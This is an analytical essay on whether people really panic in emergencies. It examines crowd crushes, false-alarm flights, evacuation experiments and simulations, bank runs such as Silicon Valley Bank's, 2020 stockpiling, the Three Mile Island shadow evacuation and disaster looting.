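A harder case is the crush at the Bethnal Green underground station in London on 3 March 1943, because the people there did fear for their lives. The Sussex briefing draws on the official inquiry and a new analysis of 85 witness statements. An air-raid siren sounded at 8.17 in the evening, and about 1,500 people entered the station in the next ten minutes, or two or three every second. At about the time British anti-aircraft rockets were fired nearby, a woman and a child fell near the foot of a badly lit stairway with no central handrail. The people behind fell over them while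 several hundred more were still trying to get in. Rescuers could not free the seriously injured until 8.45, and 173 people died.

The 1943 inquiry put much of the blame on people who mistook the rockets for German bombs and surged forward. The new analysis disputes this. The witnesses with the best view of the fall denied that a surge had caused it, and those who described surges had arrived later and stood farther back. Most of the crowd was following official instructions for when the siren sounded. But the Sussex briefing accepts that some people ran for the shelter after hearing shouts and that surges made the crush worse. At the rate people were arriving, a ten-second delay on the stairs would have added about 25 people to the crowd behind. That was enough to cause the crush, though fear probably added to the number of dead.

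### Running from a threat that is not there

Crowds that run when nothing is wrong are the hardest evidence for sceptics of panic to explain. In 2014 passengers fled a Shanghai underground train after a man fainted. According to Central Florida Public Media's *Why Did Crowd Flee Shanghai Subway After Foreigner Fainted* (2014), state media reported that a passenger had shouted that something had happened. That June another crowd had fled a train in Guangzhou after a passenger fainted and somebody yelled about a knife. One Shanghai rider thought people were on edge because of the knife attacks and the suicide bombing at Chinese railway stations earlier that year.

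In *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022) searched a decade of news reports to find out how often this happens in Britain. They found 126 false alarms, but the reports established that groups of people had run in only 26 of them. Running injured 19 people, 16 of them in a single incident. The events people ran from injured 47, including 27 at London City Airport, where an unknown gas made people cough, and 11 in a car crash at the Natural History Museum. The researchers conclude that mass flight is rare and seldom does serious harm.

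The conclusion about injuries is sound, at least for Britain. Barr and colleagues also describe competitive behaviour as rare, which is less certain. Pushing, trampling and similar acts appeared in fewer than half of the 26 incidents, but that could still be a substantial minority, and they say their method cannot establish how common any behaviour was at an incident. Competitive acts also appeared more often in the news articles than in the 124 video clips, while cooperative acts were more common on film. Barr and colleagues take this as a sign that the press exaggerates. They may be right, but short clips filmed by people at the edge of a rush could also miss the pushing in the middle.

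London and Manchester accounted for 23 of the 26 incidents with running, and false alarms peaked in 2017, when deaths from terrorism in Britain also peaked. Barr and colleagues argue that people were responding sensibly to a real risk. The match isn't exact, since Britain had five more attacks in 2014 than in 2017 but far fewer false alarms. Newspapers are also more likely to report a false alarm when terrorism is already in the news, which would explain part of the pattern.

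The 16 injuries happened on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, on 24 November 2017. Two men scuffled on an underground platform, and some people took the noise for gunshots. Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people fled, and the alarm reached Covent Garden and Marble Arch. People mistook slamming shutters and snapping planks for more gunfire, and a pop singer tweeted that there were shots in a department store. Armed police searched the area for an hour and a half before standing down. Researchers later interviewed 39 witnesses, 20 of whom had seen crowds rushing. For many of those 20, this was the first sign of trouble.

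Running was a reasonable response to what those people believed. Official British advice for such an attack is to run, then hide, then tell the police. Shoppers who ran from a false alarm usually lost no more than an afternoon, and they might have died if they had stood still in front of a real gunman. By the strict definition, most of these people did not panic. But part of the old picture of mass panic did occur, because fear passed from one person to the next and grew far out of proportion to its cause. Running can clearly spread through a crowd in this way, but the Sussex briefing finds hardly any evidence that freezing or uncontrolled weeping does.

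People on Oxford Street also showed less solidarity than those caught in the 2005 bombings. *Explaining a collective false alarm*, which draws on the 39 interviews, describes cooperation as sporadic and links it to a sense of togetherness that arose only in certain places. Some pubs let people in until they reached their usual limit and then shut the doors. People sheltered in separate shops and cellars, so they may have had little chance to feel they were facing the danger together.

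Flight becomes much more dangerous when a crowd has no room to spread out. In June 2017 thousands of football fans were watching a match on a screen in a square in Turin when robbers used a stinging spray. The crowd fled, and three people died of their injuries. Barr and colleagues suggest that the British incidents may have caused few injuries because most were smaller and people ran for less time, whereas the Turin square was relatively enclosed. Bernardini and Quagliarini, who had video of the square, thought most people ran because they saw a small group running, with no other sign of danger. According to the Sussex briefing, video alone cannot establish this, because it does not show what people had heard or what they believed was happening.

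## Theories of orderly escape and the experiments behind them

Interviews and footage suggest that most crowds in danger stay fairly orderly, but they don't show why. The reason matters when a door is blocked. People who had kept order because they trusted the queue to get them out could end up in a crush, which should be less likely if they had kept order because they cared about each other. Social scientists have traced order to new norms, attachment and a shared identity. Others start from the incentives of people who need the same exit, and try to explain why order sometimes breaks down.

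### Norms, attachment and identity

The sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian set out emergent norm theory in their 1957 book *Collective Behavior*. In Aguirre's summary, a new norm begins to form when an incident makes the usual rules useless or doubtful. People feel they must act soon but are unsure what is happening, so they look to one another. They mill about, suggest what to do, consider who has useful skills, and try things out until they settle on a rule that most accept.

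New norms take time and contact to form, so Turner and Killian's theory predicts that order will be weakest in the first seconds and among people who cannot see or hear each other. Strangers who silently formed a queue at once in the dark would be evidence against the theory, unless they queued out of habit. Smith's study of the Tower of London bombing, in which he counted 20 people who panicked, fits the theory in part. He found that groups told their members how to behave, for example to stop dashing out of the room, and concluded that both everyday norms and new ones guided people. But contact between two of the groups led to panic. Turner and Killian allowed for this, since they thought people might compete when exits were few and information was poor. The theory is hard to refute if both order and competition can count as new norms, so researchers would have to specify beforehand which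 one they expect.

The psychologist Jonathan Sime thought people in danger are drawn towards those they are attached to. He tested this on the 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, and found that ties to other evacuees strongly influenced which exit people chose. Mawson later proposed that everyone carries a mental map of familiar people and places. When a threat upsets this map, people become alarmed and head for whatever will restore it. Someone who seems to be fleeing a fire may therefore be trying to reach a sister across the room.

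This account predicts that people will pass a nearer exit to reach a companion, and that those who came alone will leave soonest. The Station nightclub fire fits these predictions well. Aguirre and his colleagues found 212 groups among the 465 people in the building. When the fire began, most of the women were near the dance floor waiting for the show, and the men in their groups were at the bar. As the smoke thickened, they set off in opposite directions to find each other. Groups whose members had been farther apart at the start lost a larger share of their members. However, attachment to companions cannot explain why strangers helped each other after the London bombings of 2005.

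The social psychologists John Drury and Stephen Reicher proposed shared identity to fill this gap. They draw on self-categorisation theory, which holds that people see themselves as individuals or as group members depending on the situation. When the same danger threatens everyone in a train carriage, passengers can come to see themselves as one group and care about a stranger's injury as they would a friend's. *The mass psychology of disasters and emergency evacuations*, a research report on this work, presents shared identity as adding to the possible influence of existing ties and everyday rules.

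If this is right, sharing a danger should make people feel more united, and those who feel more united should help more and push less. In *Everyone for themselves?*, Drury and colleagues compared survivors who had identified strongly with the crowd and survivors who had not. But interviewees recall the unity and the help together, often years later. A woman whom a stranger carried to safety may remember the crowd as united because he helped her. To find out which comes first, researchers have to create the feeling of unity in an experiment.

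### The incentive to push

The incentive account does not assume that people lose their reason or that they care about one another. In an invented example, 60 people are in a room that has one door and will fill with smoke after 80 seconds. If everyone queues, one person gets out each second and the last leaves after 60 seconds. If everyone pushes, bodies jam in the doorway and only 0.6 people get out each second, so 48 escape (80 × 0.6) and 12 do not.

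As long as the others queue, nobody needs to push, because even the sixtieth person will get out. Once the others push, someone who stands politely aside will probably be among the 12 who don't get out, while someone who joins in has about an 80 percent chance of escaping. Pushing is then each person's best move, although everyone would be safer in a queue. Either pattern can sustain itself, so a lot depends on what people expect of each other. A false rumour of pushing could be enough to start it, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

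Whether people queue also depends on when the smoke arrives. If it arrives after 50 seconds, ten people will still be inside even if everyone queues perfectly. Those at the back then have nothing to lose by pushing, and the people ahead of them must push to keep their places.

| Case (60 people, one door) | Get out | Left inside |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone queues, smoke after 80 seconds | 60 | 0 |
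| Everyone pushes, smoke after 80 seconds | 48 | 12 |
| Everyone hesitates for 32 seconds, then queues, smoke after 80 seconds | 48 | 12 |
| Everyone queues, smoke after 50 seconds | 50 | 10 |
| Everyone pushes, smoke after 50 seconds | 30 | 30 |

On this account, people should stay orderly while they believe the queue will get them out, and stop when they no longer believe it. The account would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if people at the back of a hopeless queue usually stayed in line.

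The psychologist Alexander Mintz tested the idea in 1951 with a large glass bottle. He used groups of 15 to 21 people, and each person held a string attached to a cone inside the bottle. The neck let only one cone out at a time. Water rose from the bottom, and everyone had to get their cone out before it got wet. When Mintz ran this as a contest with small cash prizes and fines, the cones jammed in more than half of the trials. When he asked people to work together, there were no serious jams, even when accomplices shouted and screamed to create excitement.

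Nobody in Mintz's experiment was in danger, so fear cannot explain the jams. The prizes and fines can, but a contest also encourages people to treat each other as rivals, and Drury and Reicher would expect rivals to get in each other's way even with no money at stake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that calm people can jam an exit than that prizes and fines alone caused the jams.

In 1965 Harold Kelley and three colleagues added a threat. Participants had to pass one at a time through a simulated exit before time ran out, and some expected an electric shock if they failed. A smaller share escaped when the threatened penalty was harsher or the group was larger. More escaped when participants could signal that they were confident and willing to wait. The signal changed what each person could expect of the others, which is what matters in the door example.

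Fear probably does some harm of its own. In a Japanese experiment, people tried to escape a computer maze with a view from inside it, and often collided with one another. Fear made the jams worse, made people take longer to get out, especially the last to escape, and slowed their learning of the maze. Incentives alone don't obviously explain the slower learning.

### Does pushing slow a crowd down?

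The door example assumes that pushing reduces the flow. The best-known support is a computer model by Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*. Each simulated person weighs 80 kilograms, has a desired speed and direction, and takes about half a second to adjust to them. A repulsive force keeps people apart. When bodies touch, another force resists compression, and friction makes it harder for them to slide past each other.

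Helbing and colleagues placed 200 simulated people in a room 15 metres square with a door one metre wide, and raised the speed at which they wanted to move. The room emptied faster as this speed rose to about 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walk. At higher speeds, people formed arches across the door that held for a moment and then broke, releasing several people at once. The room took longer to empty, an effect the researchers called "faster is slower". At desired speeds above about five metres a second, the pressure injured some people, who became obstacles for the rest. In an extension of the model, waiting makes people impatient, so they try to move faster, clog the door and have to wait longer.

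The effect appears only if friction between bodies is strong enough. Helbing and colleagues said they could not find suitable data on real escapes to test the model, so they fitted it to measurements of ordinary pedestrian flow. Haghani and Ronchi add that "desired speed" is hard to define for someone stuck in a crowd, which makes the simulated speeds hard to compare with real urgency.

Tests with people have given mixed results. In a controlled experiment that Haghani and Ronchi describe, participants who left forcefully but without aggression got out significantly more efficiently than those who left calmly and patiently. If hurrying also raised the flow in the door example, to 1.2 people a second, all 60 people would be out in 50 seconds. This may not contradict Helbing's model, because the volunteers may never have pushed hard enough to form arches. But it makes "stay calm and go slowly"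 doubtful advice for a room that is filling with smoke. Other researchers have tested ants and mice. Mice escaping from a pool of water left in the irregular bursts that the model had predicted, but Haghani and Ronchi regard animal experiments as an invalid test of the model. Because mice don't queue, experiments with them can at most show how bodies clog an exit, not whether people stop queuing when they are in danger.

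Helbing and colleagues also simulated 90 people in a smoky room with two exits they could not see. Each person searched alone, followed the average direction of those nearby, or did some of both. The researchers called the weight given to following others the "panic parameter". More people escaped when this weight was moderate, because some found an exit and others followed them. When everyone only followed, the crowd tended to jam at one exit. But the parameter measures only imitation, and the model does not represent fear. Aguirre cites a 2020 paper in which Wang argues that the equations describe a kind of rational mechanics and that "stress" would be a better word than "panic".

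Volunteers don't copy each other as readily as these simulated people. Haghani and Sarvi (2019), which Aguirre called in 2025 the most recent and thorough study he knew of, found that people leaving a space tended to avoid the exit that most others were using. Greater urgency did not change this tendency. Neuroscience News' *What Causes Mass Panic in Emergency Situations?* describes a virtual evacuation, led by Mehdi Moussaïd of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, in which participants had to leave a building with four exits, only one of which worked. An arrow on the screen showed some of them the way, and the others knew that somebody had this information but not who. Under stress, people followed their neighbours more, but Aguirre reports that this was because the crowding put more neighbours around them, and that their individual tendency to imitate was also unchanged.

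The volunteers faced a different decision from the shoppers on Oxford Street in 2017, many of whom ran because others were running, so the two cases need not conflict. The volunteers knew they had to leave and were choosing a route, and a crowded exit is a good reason to try another. The shoppers did not yet know whether there was any danger, and for many of them a running crowd was the first evidence of it.

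### The smoke-filled room

Other people's behaviour can also persuade someone to stay put. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had male students at Columbia University fill in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a small wall vent. They stopped the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported it, 12 of them within about two minutes. Ten others each sat with two accomplices who looked at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, and only one of the ten reported it.

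Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary participants, and in only three groups did anyone report the smoke. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, almost every group would have done so, since the chance of all three failing to report it would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 2 percent. By the end the smoke was thick enough to make people cough and rub their eyes. Those who had kept quiet all said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. They had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas".

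Each student who tried to look calm gave the others a reason to think that nothing was wrong. In a companion paper, Darley and Latané describe how people who know others are present but cannot see what they are doing can hold back because they assume somebody else has already acted. Neither process requires indifference to others. Drury, Novelli and Stott point out in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* that most alarms are false or tests, so staying put may not be bad reasoning either.

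The groups in the waiting room did agree on how to behave, as emergent norm theory would predict, but the norm they settled on was to sit in the smoke. In the door example, hesitating for 32 seconds and then queuing perfectly leaves as many people inside as pushing from the start. The experiment cannot show how long people would sit in a real fire, because the smoke was harmless and there were no flames, heat or screams to make the danger clear. It does help explain why people so often lose time before they move. This kind of delay has little to do with loyalty, as the students were strangers and had nobody to wait for.

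### Helping strangers in the laboratory

To test the effects of shared identity, researchers have to give volunteers a chance to help or push someone. Drury's team considered two ways to do this ethically, according to the University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation (ESRC project)*. They could have volunteers evacuate a real room, or have them escape a fire in a virtual underground station modelled on a computer game. The team developed the virtual station further.

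Drury and his colleagues ran three studies with it. In an immersive laboratory, the shared threat of the fire made participants identify more with the crowd. In the second study, those who identified more strongly helped more and pushed less, but helpful people may simply have felt closer to others. In the third study, the researchers therefore varied participants' sense of identity, along with the size of the group, and got similar results. This is better evidence for the theory than the interviews, because the researchers influenced people's sense of identity before observing their behaviour. But participants may have guessed what was expected of them, and pushing a figure on a screen doesn't hurt anyone. The team called the technology only a promising start.

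*Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (Moussaïd and Trauernicht, 2016) describes a game in which helping others cost players money. The 104 participants, recruited in Berlin, had an average age of about 25. A player's chance of escape began at 100 percent and fell steadily to zero while they stayed in the game. Eight others, who could not help themselves, each had a 10 percent chance. Helping one of them raised that person's chance to 60 percent and lowered the player's own by 10 percentage points. Players knew that their choices affected what other participants were paid.

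In the everyday version, players imagined helping people find their trains. They had 60 seconds and could win one euro. In the emergency version, they imagined an explosion at the station, had 15 seconds, and stood to lose four euros if they failed to escape. On average they helped 3.71 people in the everyday version and 3.11 in the emergency, but they were equally willing to help, giving up about 43 percentage points of their own chance of success in both. They hesitated for less time in the emergency, 1.8 seconds against 3.5, but each second reduced their chance so much more that the delay lowered it by 12 points instead of 6.

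When a ship sinks in 18 minutes, as the *Lusitania* did, fewer people may help others only because they run out of time, so it is risky to infer their motives from the outcome.

Moussaïd and Trauernicht think the players were trying to be fair, and stopped helping when their own chance of escaping had fallen to about the 60 percent they were giving others. That is plausible, but the experiment never varied the 60 percent, so players may have been willing to give up a little under half of their chance whatever others received. Each act of help also gave the other person five times what the player gave up, and giving up a place in a lifeboat does not multiply the benefit in this way. Players could not push each other either, so the game measures generosity but not competition.

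Players responded to the emergency differently. A separate test, in which they divided money between themselves and someone else, classed 77 of the 104 as prosocial (inclined to help others) and 26 as individualists. In the emergency, 44 percent of the prosocial players gave up more of their own chance than they had in the everyday version, while 52 percent of the individualists gave up less. Moussaïd and Trauernicht conclude that emergencies amplify the tendencies people already have. The evidence is modest, because the correlation between a player's everyday helping and the change was only 0.24, and everyone played the emergency version last. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, it might help explain why survivors of the same event describe some people applying tourniquets and others trampling people.

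*Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes in a Mass Decontamination* reports a field experiment in which volunteers went through decontamination as if after a chemical release, and responders explained more to some groups than to others. In the statistical analysis, good communication was linked to a stronger sense of identity and more cooperation, which supports the identity account. But observers saw the most help in the group that received only brief communication. The researchers suggest that these people had to help each other because the responders gave them so little. Perhaps need prompts people to help as much as unity does, and the two usually occur together in a disaster.

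### What volunteers in no danger can show

Experiments are good at showing causes. Mintz could produce or prevent jams by changing the instructions, and Latané and Darley could vary who was in the room while keeping the smoke the same. Researchers who interview survivors of a nightclub fire can't vary its conditions. Experiments also show which explanations are unnecessary. Mintz's bottle experiment shows that a crowd can block its own exit without anyone being terrified.

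These experiments cannot show how often people panic in the strict sense, because no ethics committee would allow an experiment designed to cause panic. The threats are mild. Moussaïd and Trauernicht's players risked four of the 14 euros they were given at the start, and even Kelley's electric shocks were far less threatening than a fire. Most participants are also strangers to each other, so the best evidence about attachment still comes from fires such as Summerland and the Station.

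The theories disagree about whether real danger makes people more selfish than they are in the laboratory. Higher stakes increase the reward for pushing, but they also make it more obvious that everyone shares the danger, which on Drury and Reicher's account should bring people closer together. The experiments have hardly tested which effect is stronger, because none could put participants' lives at risk.

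The COVID-19 pandemic offered a partial way round this. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* describes a game in which people contribute to a common fund and all risk a loss if it falls short of a threshold. The researchers ran it in 2018 and again, with people from the same population, during the first wave in 2020. Participants contributed about as much as before, and groups were about as likely to reach the threshold. People held slightly more strongly to their norms about contributing, but agreed on much the same amounts. The danger was real, but it was slow and unrelated to the game, so people might still behave differently in a smoke-filled building when others want to use the only exit.

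## Bank runs, stockpiling, mass evacuation and looting

Journalists and officials also use the word "panic" for events other than a rush for the exits, such as when depositors empty a bank, shoppers clear the shelves of soap, or a hundred thousand people leave an area after the authorities have advised a few thousand to go. These events can do a lot of harm. They also leave better records than a fire does, because banks log withdrawals and shops log sales. The records don't show why people acted as they did, so to judge whether they acted sensibly, one has to ask what somebody in their position could expect to gain by joining in and lose by holding back.

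### How a run can ruin a sound bank

A bank lets customers withdraw their money on any day but lends most of it for years. If too many customers want it back at once, the bank has to sell its loans quickly and at low prices. Diamond and Dybvig explained in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) that such a bank can settle into more than one outcome, depending on how confident its depositors are.

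Suppose 100 people have each deposited £1. The bank's loans will grow by 10 percent if it holds them, but will fetch only 80p in the pound if it sells them early. Twenty depositors need their money now. To raise £20, the bank sells £25 of its loans. The remaining £75 grows to £82.50, so each of the 80 people who waited gets about £1.03. That is more than the £1 they could have withdrawn, so depositors who can wait have no reason to withdraw early.

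If all 100 people ask for their money at once, the bank sells everything for £80. It pays the first 80 people in the queue and has nothing left for the other 20. A depositor who expects this does better to join the queue, because queuing gives an 80 percent chance of getting the £1 back and waiting gives none.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Loans the bank must sell | What each person who waits receives |
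|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £1.10 |
| 20 | £25 | £1.03 |
| 26 | £32.50 | just over £1 |
| 27 | £33.75 | just under £1 |
| 40 | £50 | £0.92 |
| 60 | £75 | £0.69 |
| 80 | £100 | nothing |

Depositors are better off waiting if they expect 26 or fewer people to withdraw, and better off withdrawing if they expect 27 or more. A bank run can therefore happen even if everyone is right about the loans. As with pushing towards a single door, withdrawing makes sense for each person who expects enough others to do it, but it harms the group.

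Diamond's (2007) version, in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, has 100 depositors, 25 of whom need their money early. The bank can sell its assets early without a loss, but it has promised early withdrawers $1.28 for each dollar they put in, so it could not pay everyone at once. In this example, depositors should run if they expect more than about 56 percent of the others to withdraw.

Since that is far above the normal 25 percent, Diamond thinks an unexpected run needs a signal that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. Even a false newspaper story would be enough, because depositors who know it is wrong may still withdraw if they expect others to act on it. Diamond also suggests that a bank should have a large lobby, because passers-by who see a queue on the street may conclude that a run has begun.

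Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* argues that runs usually follow some event that casts doubt on a bank's assets, rather than rumour alone. In the United States between 1863 and 1913, they typically came at the peak of a business cycle, when depositors could foresee that borrowers would soon start to default. Withdrawing then makes sense even if nobody else withdraws. If the loans in the example were going to lose 10 percent instead of gaining it, a depositor who waited would get only 90p.

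The two explanations are hard to tell apart in historical records because news of a coming slump lowers the value of a bank's loans and is also a signal that every depositor sees.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank whose customers came largely from the technology industry, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because buyers could get better rates elsewhere. The bank could have held the bonds until they paid out in full, but the technology sector was slowing and customers were already drawing down their deposits.

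On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it was selling securities and intended to raise capital. The next day depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after, according to *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve's summary of its review. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

Withdrawing uninsured money was a reasonable precaution, although the speed of the run makes it look like panic. Federal insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor, and more than nine-tenths of the bank's deposits were uninsured. A company with $5 million in the account risked losing access to the money it needed for wages, and could move it with an online transfer. The transfer would have been a minor inconvenience if the bank survived, and might have saved the business if it failed.

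Diamond says a bank is safer if its depositors do not all follow the same news sources. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were in one industry, and many knew each other or shared the same investors. Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank* reports that social media talk about a run surged before uninsured depositors withdrew their money. From these messages, customers could learn about the bank and about what other customers were likely to do, and either was a reason to withdraw.

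It is less clear whether the bank was sound. Its bonds would have paid out in full if it had been able to hold them for years, but at that week's prices it had lost much of its capital. The Federal Reserve (2023), which had been the bank's main federal supervisor and so was partly judging itself, attributed the failure to "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also criticised its own supervisors. It has since hired an outside firm, Starling, to re-examine the case. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* acknowledges that staff carried out the first review quickly and within a limited scope. A July 2026 letter to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), questioned whether the new review was a waste of money and noted reports that the firm had asked for two extensions. The review may shift some of the blame between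 managers and supervisors, but it is unlikely to show that an uninsured depositor would have been wiser to wait on 9 March.

Depositors who waited lost nothing, because on 12 March the US government promised to pay every depositor in full, but the first to withdraw could not have counted on that.

### Stocking up before the lockdown

In March 2020 British newspapers reported that shoppers were filling trolleys with toilet paper, and politicians asked the public to behave responsibly. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, checked these reports against the purchases of 17,093 households, a broadly representative sample of Great Britain whose members scanned the barcode of everything they brought home. The researchers compared the four weeks before the lockdown of 23 March with the same weeks in 2019.

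Spending on staples such as rice and canned food peaked on 14 March at more than 80 percent above the same day a year earlier, and spending on household supplies peaked that day at nearly 75 percent above. Over the four weeks, households bought more than twice as much soap as in 2019, 75 percent more soup that keeps without refrigeration, 54 percent more rice and noodles and 49 percent more dried pasta. But the quantity bought rose by more than 25 percent in only 30 of 138 product categories.

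Few of the extra packs went to hoarders. Across those 30 categories, an average of 70 percent of the increase came from people buying the product more often, and most of that came from households that would not normally have bought it in those weeks. Shoppers made only a few more trips than usual, but they were more likely to pick up pasta or soap on each trip, and they took slightly more of it.

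This can empty a shelf, as in the following example, whose numbers are invented but roughly match the study's proportions. In a normal month, 30 of a shop's 100 customers buy two packs of pasta each, and the shop orders 60 packs. This month 40 customers want an average of 2.2 packs each, which raises demand by 47 percent to 88 packs. The shop runs out, although hardly anyone has done anything unusual. Of the extra 28 packs, 20 are for ten customers who want the normal two packs each but would usually have bought none that month.

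A limit on packs per customer would therefore have prevented only part of the rise. O'Connell and colleagues calculated that a limit of two packs per transaction throughout the four weeks would have cut the average rise in the 30 categories from 44 percent to 34 percent. The effect would have been smaller if shoppers had got round the limit by coming back the next day or choosing another brand. Supermarkets brought in their limits during the last days before the lockdown, when demand was already falling.

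The purchases were sensible for most households. People expected to spend weeks at home and eat meals there that they usually bought elsewhere, and spending on staples did stay above its 2019 level after the lockdown began. Households also had reason to buy early if they thought others were about to. But the data don't show people's motives, and some people may have bought more than the risk justified. O'Connell and colleagues cite a supply-chain game experiment by Croson and colleagues, in which players ordered far too much stock even after the researchers had removed the sensible reasons for doing so.

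Households in the highest occupational group bought 54 percent more of the 30 products, and those in the lowest group bought 33 percent more. The lowest group includes people who live on the state pension or benefits, and money probably limited how much they could stockpile. The poorest households therefore had the smallest stocks when the shelves emptied, but the difference doesn't mean that richer households were more frightened.

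Chronopoulos, Lukas and Wilson (2020), in *Consumer Spending Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found a similar surge in grocery spending among 98,796 British consumers in the two weeks after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. They describe the surge as consistent with panic buying. It is equally consistent with the pattern in the scanner data, since spending totals cannot show whether a few people bought a lot or many people each bought a little more. Neither dataset records shoppers' motives, so calling the surge panic buying is an inference.

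### Leaving Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The next day Governor Dick Thornburgh said there was no cause for alarm, including for pregnant women, small children and the food supply.

On Friday morning, officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission heard of a high radiation reading, 1,200 millirems an hour. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, they recommended an evacuation without finding out whether the reading came from inside or outside the plant grounds. The official who passed on the recommendation apparently chose the distance of ten miles downwind himself. An air-raid siren sounded in Harrisburg, and whoever set it off never came forward.

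Thornburgh did not order the evacuation. He first asked everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. He then advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave the area within five miles of the plant, in a televised statement that WHYY's *40 years later, the prospect of a Three Mile Island-related evacuation remains daunting* reproduces. By the usual estimate, this applied to about 3,400 people. PBS puts the number who left within days at 140,000, about 40 times the number he had advised to leave.

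Some of the gap arose because young children left with their families. But even if each of the 3,400 had travelled with three relatives, only 13,600 people would have gone, about a tenth of the total. The rest left although the authorities had not advised them to, which is called a shadow evacuation.

ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an entry in an online history of engineering, describes over 100,000 "panic-stricken residents" fleeing the area. The number is well supported, though estimates vary, but it doesn't justify calling the people who left panic-stricken, because it shows little about their state of mind. Some residents had begun to pack on Wednesday, before the governor said anything about leaving. One computer technician told Time magazine that his family had its travel clothes ready but would not go unless told to, since any harm had probably been done on the first day. A neighbour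 who had always trusted the company when it said the plant was safe decided to leave, saying that she no longer knew what to believe and that going was better than doing nothing.

Neither of them was unreasonable. On Thursday the governor had specifically reassured pregnant women, and on Friday he told them to leave. The utility's vice president had told reporters that he did not see why the company had to tell them everything it did. The advice itself also gave other people some reason to worry. If the air four miles from the plant was too dangerous for a four-year-old, it might also be dangerous for a six-year-old at the same distance or a pregnant woman six miles away.

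Later measurements showed that hardly anyone had needed to leave. People within five miles received an average dose of about 9 millirems, a small fraction of what they get from natural sources in a year. Residents could not have known this on Friday, and the federal officials who had recommended a much larger evacuation based on an unchecked number did not know it either.

Shadow evacuation can still be dangerous. If the road out of town carries 1,000 cars an hour, 500 households told to leave the area near a plant, with one car each, could be gone in half an hour. If 4,500 households from farther away set off at the same time, the queue takes five hours to clear, and some of the families in most danger will be near the back. Each of the 4,500 has made a cautious choice and added only a few seconds to the wait. Shadow evacuation did not matter much at Three Mile Island, because people left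 over several days and little radiation had escaped, but it could lead to deaths in a faster accident.

### Looting

Looting differs from bank runs, stockpiling and evacuation because it means taking other people's property. This section includes it because officials expect it along with panic and often prepare for both.

Quarantelli (2008), in *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that looting is still very rare in typical disasters in Western-type societies. He thought it was unclear how common looting is elsewhere, and accepted that mass looting can happen in catastrophes if other social conditions favour it. Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths*, an opinion piece from the magazine's former blog network, reports that 70 to 90 percent of disaster survivors heard that looting had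 occurred. When researchers followed up such rumours, they usually found one or two incidents or a misunderstanding, so hearing about looting is very weak evidence that it took place.

People usually cite New Orleans against this view. After the levees failed in August 2005, people took goods from shops in many parts of the city while the police were overwhelmed. Some took water and food, and others took electronics and jewellery. Many of the reports of violence were false, but a lot of the looting was real. Its extent is hard to judge from crime figures. Most residents had left, so a burglary rate per resident depends on how many had stayed, and police who are rescuing people from roofs record few burglaries.

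Whether people were described as looting depended partly on their race. Two similar photographs from the flooded city show people wading through chest-deep water with food. One caption described two white people as "finding" the food, while the other described a black person as "looting". Any count of looting based on such captions would have the same bias.

In the days after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile in February 2010, crowds stripped supermarkets in Concepción, the country's second-largest urban area, and the government imposed a curfew and sent in troops. This is a harder case for Quarantelli than New Orleans, because most of the city was still standing. His conclusion allows for it, since he claimed only that looting is rare in typical disasters in one kind of society. But if researchers call every disaster with mass looting a catastrophe because of the looting, no event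 could count against his claim. To test it, they would have to classify each event by its physical damage and the state of local services before looking at what people stole.

According to the Scientific American piece, crime rates rarely rise after disasters, except for domestic violence, which researchers have found to increase and which people report more often. The piece gives no figures. Reported crime can stay low because people commit few crimes, because shops are shut and houses full, or because victims have more urgent things to do than call the police. The rise in domestic violence is harder to dismiss, since the same obstacles to reporting would have lowered the count.

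The evidence suggests that widespread looting is uncommon but not a myth. It has happened on a large scale at least twice this century, in places where people saw no sign that the police or fresh supplies were coming. Some looting resembles a bank run. Once other people are emptying an unstaffed supermarket and nobody expects a delivery, a parent who waits for it to reopen may go home with nothing. That reasoning applies to milk and bottled water, while taking a television is theft for gain, and neither involves panic.

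### What officials can usefully tell people

Most people in these cases acted sensibly on what they knew. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank had strong reasons to withdraw their money, and most shoppers in March 2020 had fair reasons to buy a little extra. The danger that residents fled around Three Mile Island turned out to be small, but they had to decide on the basis of contradictory statements. The people who most clearly seem to have acted irrationally are the minority of shoppers who bought far more than they could use, and the officials who recommended evacuating a ten-mile strip because of one unconfirmed radiation reading.

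Telling people to stay calm can help those who overestimate the danger, but it does nothing for a depositor who has correctly worked out that the last 20 people in the queue will get nothing. It may even make things worse. When a minister asks the public to stop panic buying, a household that had not thought about pasta learns that others are buying it.

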